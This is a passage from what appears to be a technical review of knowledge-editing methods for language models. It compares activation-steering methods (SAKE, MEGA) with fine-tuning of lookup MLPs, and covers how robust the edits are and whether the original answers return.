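Wang and colleagues didn't test whether SADR affects the return of original answers, and it could make the problem worse. Strong attention to the edited subject helps the new object outweigh whatever still supports the original one. SADR restrains that attention, so a smaller push from the added text or a late head might be enough to bring back the original answer. The slightly lower paraphrase scores are consistent with this, but a test with such text is needed to confirm it or rule it out.

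### Steering activations instead of changing weights

Cao and colleagues found that attention in the middle and late layers delivers the new answer, and they used this finding to design MEGA. MEGA uses activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal vectors while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged.

MEGA builds on an earlier method, SAKE. Both collect vectors from two sets of prompts, one that represents the behaviour before the edit and one that represents the wanted behaviour. They then learn a linear map from the first set to the second:

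m(h) = Ah + b

SAKE applies the map to the residual stream only at the final layer. MEGA applies it to the residual stream over a range of layers, such as 15 to 40 in GPT-2 XL, just after attention adds its output. In both methods, a scope detector first checks whether the prompt is close enough to the edited fact. If it isn't, the model runs unchanged.

Cao and colleagues tested both with the prompts they had used to challenge ROME's edits. The table shows how often the model still produced the new object.

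| Model | Method | Edit prompt | Doubt about the new object | Old fact stated as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 81% | 25% | 3% |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEGA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MEMIT | 100% | 12% | 54% |
| LLaMA2-7B | SAKE | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MEGA | 99% | 100% | 97% |

MEGA resists these prompts almost completely, but so does SAKE, which doesn't specifically target attention. MEGA's success may therefore be due more to what the two methods share, including the scope detector and a map that can override what the model has computed.

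Comparisons between components don't settle it either. In GPT-2 XL, steering only MLP outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new object on about 3% of edit prompts, while steering only attention outputs produced it on 98%. This favours attention as a place to intervene, but steering the whole residual stream worked about as well. MEGA's target, the residual stream after attention, also contains everything that earlier MLP layers added.

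A more basic weakness of the challenge prompts is that both kinds mention the new object, so a model can score well by repeating it. In one setting, steering attention in layers 0 to 25 of GPT-2 XL produced the new object on 16% of edit prompts but on every prompt that cast doubt on it. In LLaMA2-7B, steering MLP outputs in layers 15 to 27 produced it on under 1% of edit prompts but on 48% and 61% of the two kinds of challenge prompt. A high score on these prompts therefore doesn't show that the edit worked, let alone that the original answer can't return.

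Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the original fact remains in the model, and a prompt outside the detector's range gets the unedited model's answer. The detector also largely determines specificity, which is why *SAKE* reports no separate specificity scores when it compares two ways of steering. In Cao and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-7B, specificity was 88.8% whichever component they steered. MEGA's detector uses the distance between prompts, so a long Wikipedia passage before the question might push the prompt out of range. Neither method has results on that kind of text.

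Steering did help when the prompt didn't name the edited subject. For example, after an edit to Prince's sibling, a model might be asked who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is. On such questions, GPT-2 XL answered 45% correctly with MEGA, 35% with SAKE and 0% with ROME. For LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 25%, 24% and 4%. However, the steering methods learn from paraphrases and from ten prompts about logical consequences of each edit, while ROME uses neither. MEGA was also less reliable than ROME on the edit prompts for these facts (80% against 96% in GPT-2 XL, and 82% against 99% in LLaMA2-7B).

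### Fine-tuning where the model looks facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested an approach close to the opposite of editing late attention, which is to edit the MLP layers that first add a fact to the subject's vector. It tested whether these edits last better than edits to the components that most directly affect the output, which tend to be those that extract the answer.

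They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only the chosen components. To find the layers that look up athletes' sports, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from the model's internal vectors and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, they first found the heads and MLPs that write the answer directly, then the earlier MLPs that contribute most through them. For comparison, they fine-tuned sets of components with the same number of weights, chosen by methods such as the noise-and-restore test. As further controls, they fine-tuned random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

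Unlike most developers of editing methods, Guo and colleagues tested directly whether the edited model could still recall the original answer. They gave it a few worked examples, then multiple-choice questions that offered both the original and the new answer. They also retrained the model on the original answers for half of the edited facts and checked whether the original answers for the other half came back.

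Edits to the lookup MLPs held up best. The original answer was harder to elicit in the multiple-choice format, and retraining restored it more slowly or not at all. Classifiers that read the internal vectors also detected the new answer more often and the original less often. Edits to components chosen by their effect on the output often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and they changed the extraction components more than the lookup ones.

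These results fit better with the idea that late heads depend on what the MLP layers write, as Geva and colleagues found when they fed attention less enriched subject vectors, than with the idea that the heads hold enough of a fact to restore it on their own. If the heads did hold that much, the original answer should be easy to recover after an edit confined to the lookup MLPs.

This comparison is relative, so an edit that resists better than the alternatives can still leave the original answer recoverable for some facts. Fine-tuning many MLP weights may also remove more of the original fact than ROME or MEMIT does with a small change to a few matrices. And a multiple-choice question differs from the contexts in which Xie and colleagues saw answers return, because it names both the new object and the original. One could run Xie and colleagues' prompts on a model with edited lookup MLPs and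 measure what the late heads write. If those heads still wrote the original object when the text didn't contain it, their own weights would be a likely source.
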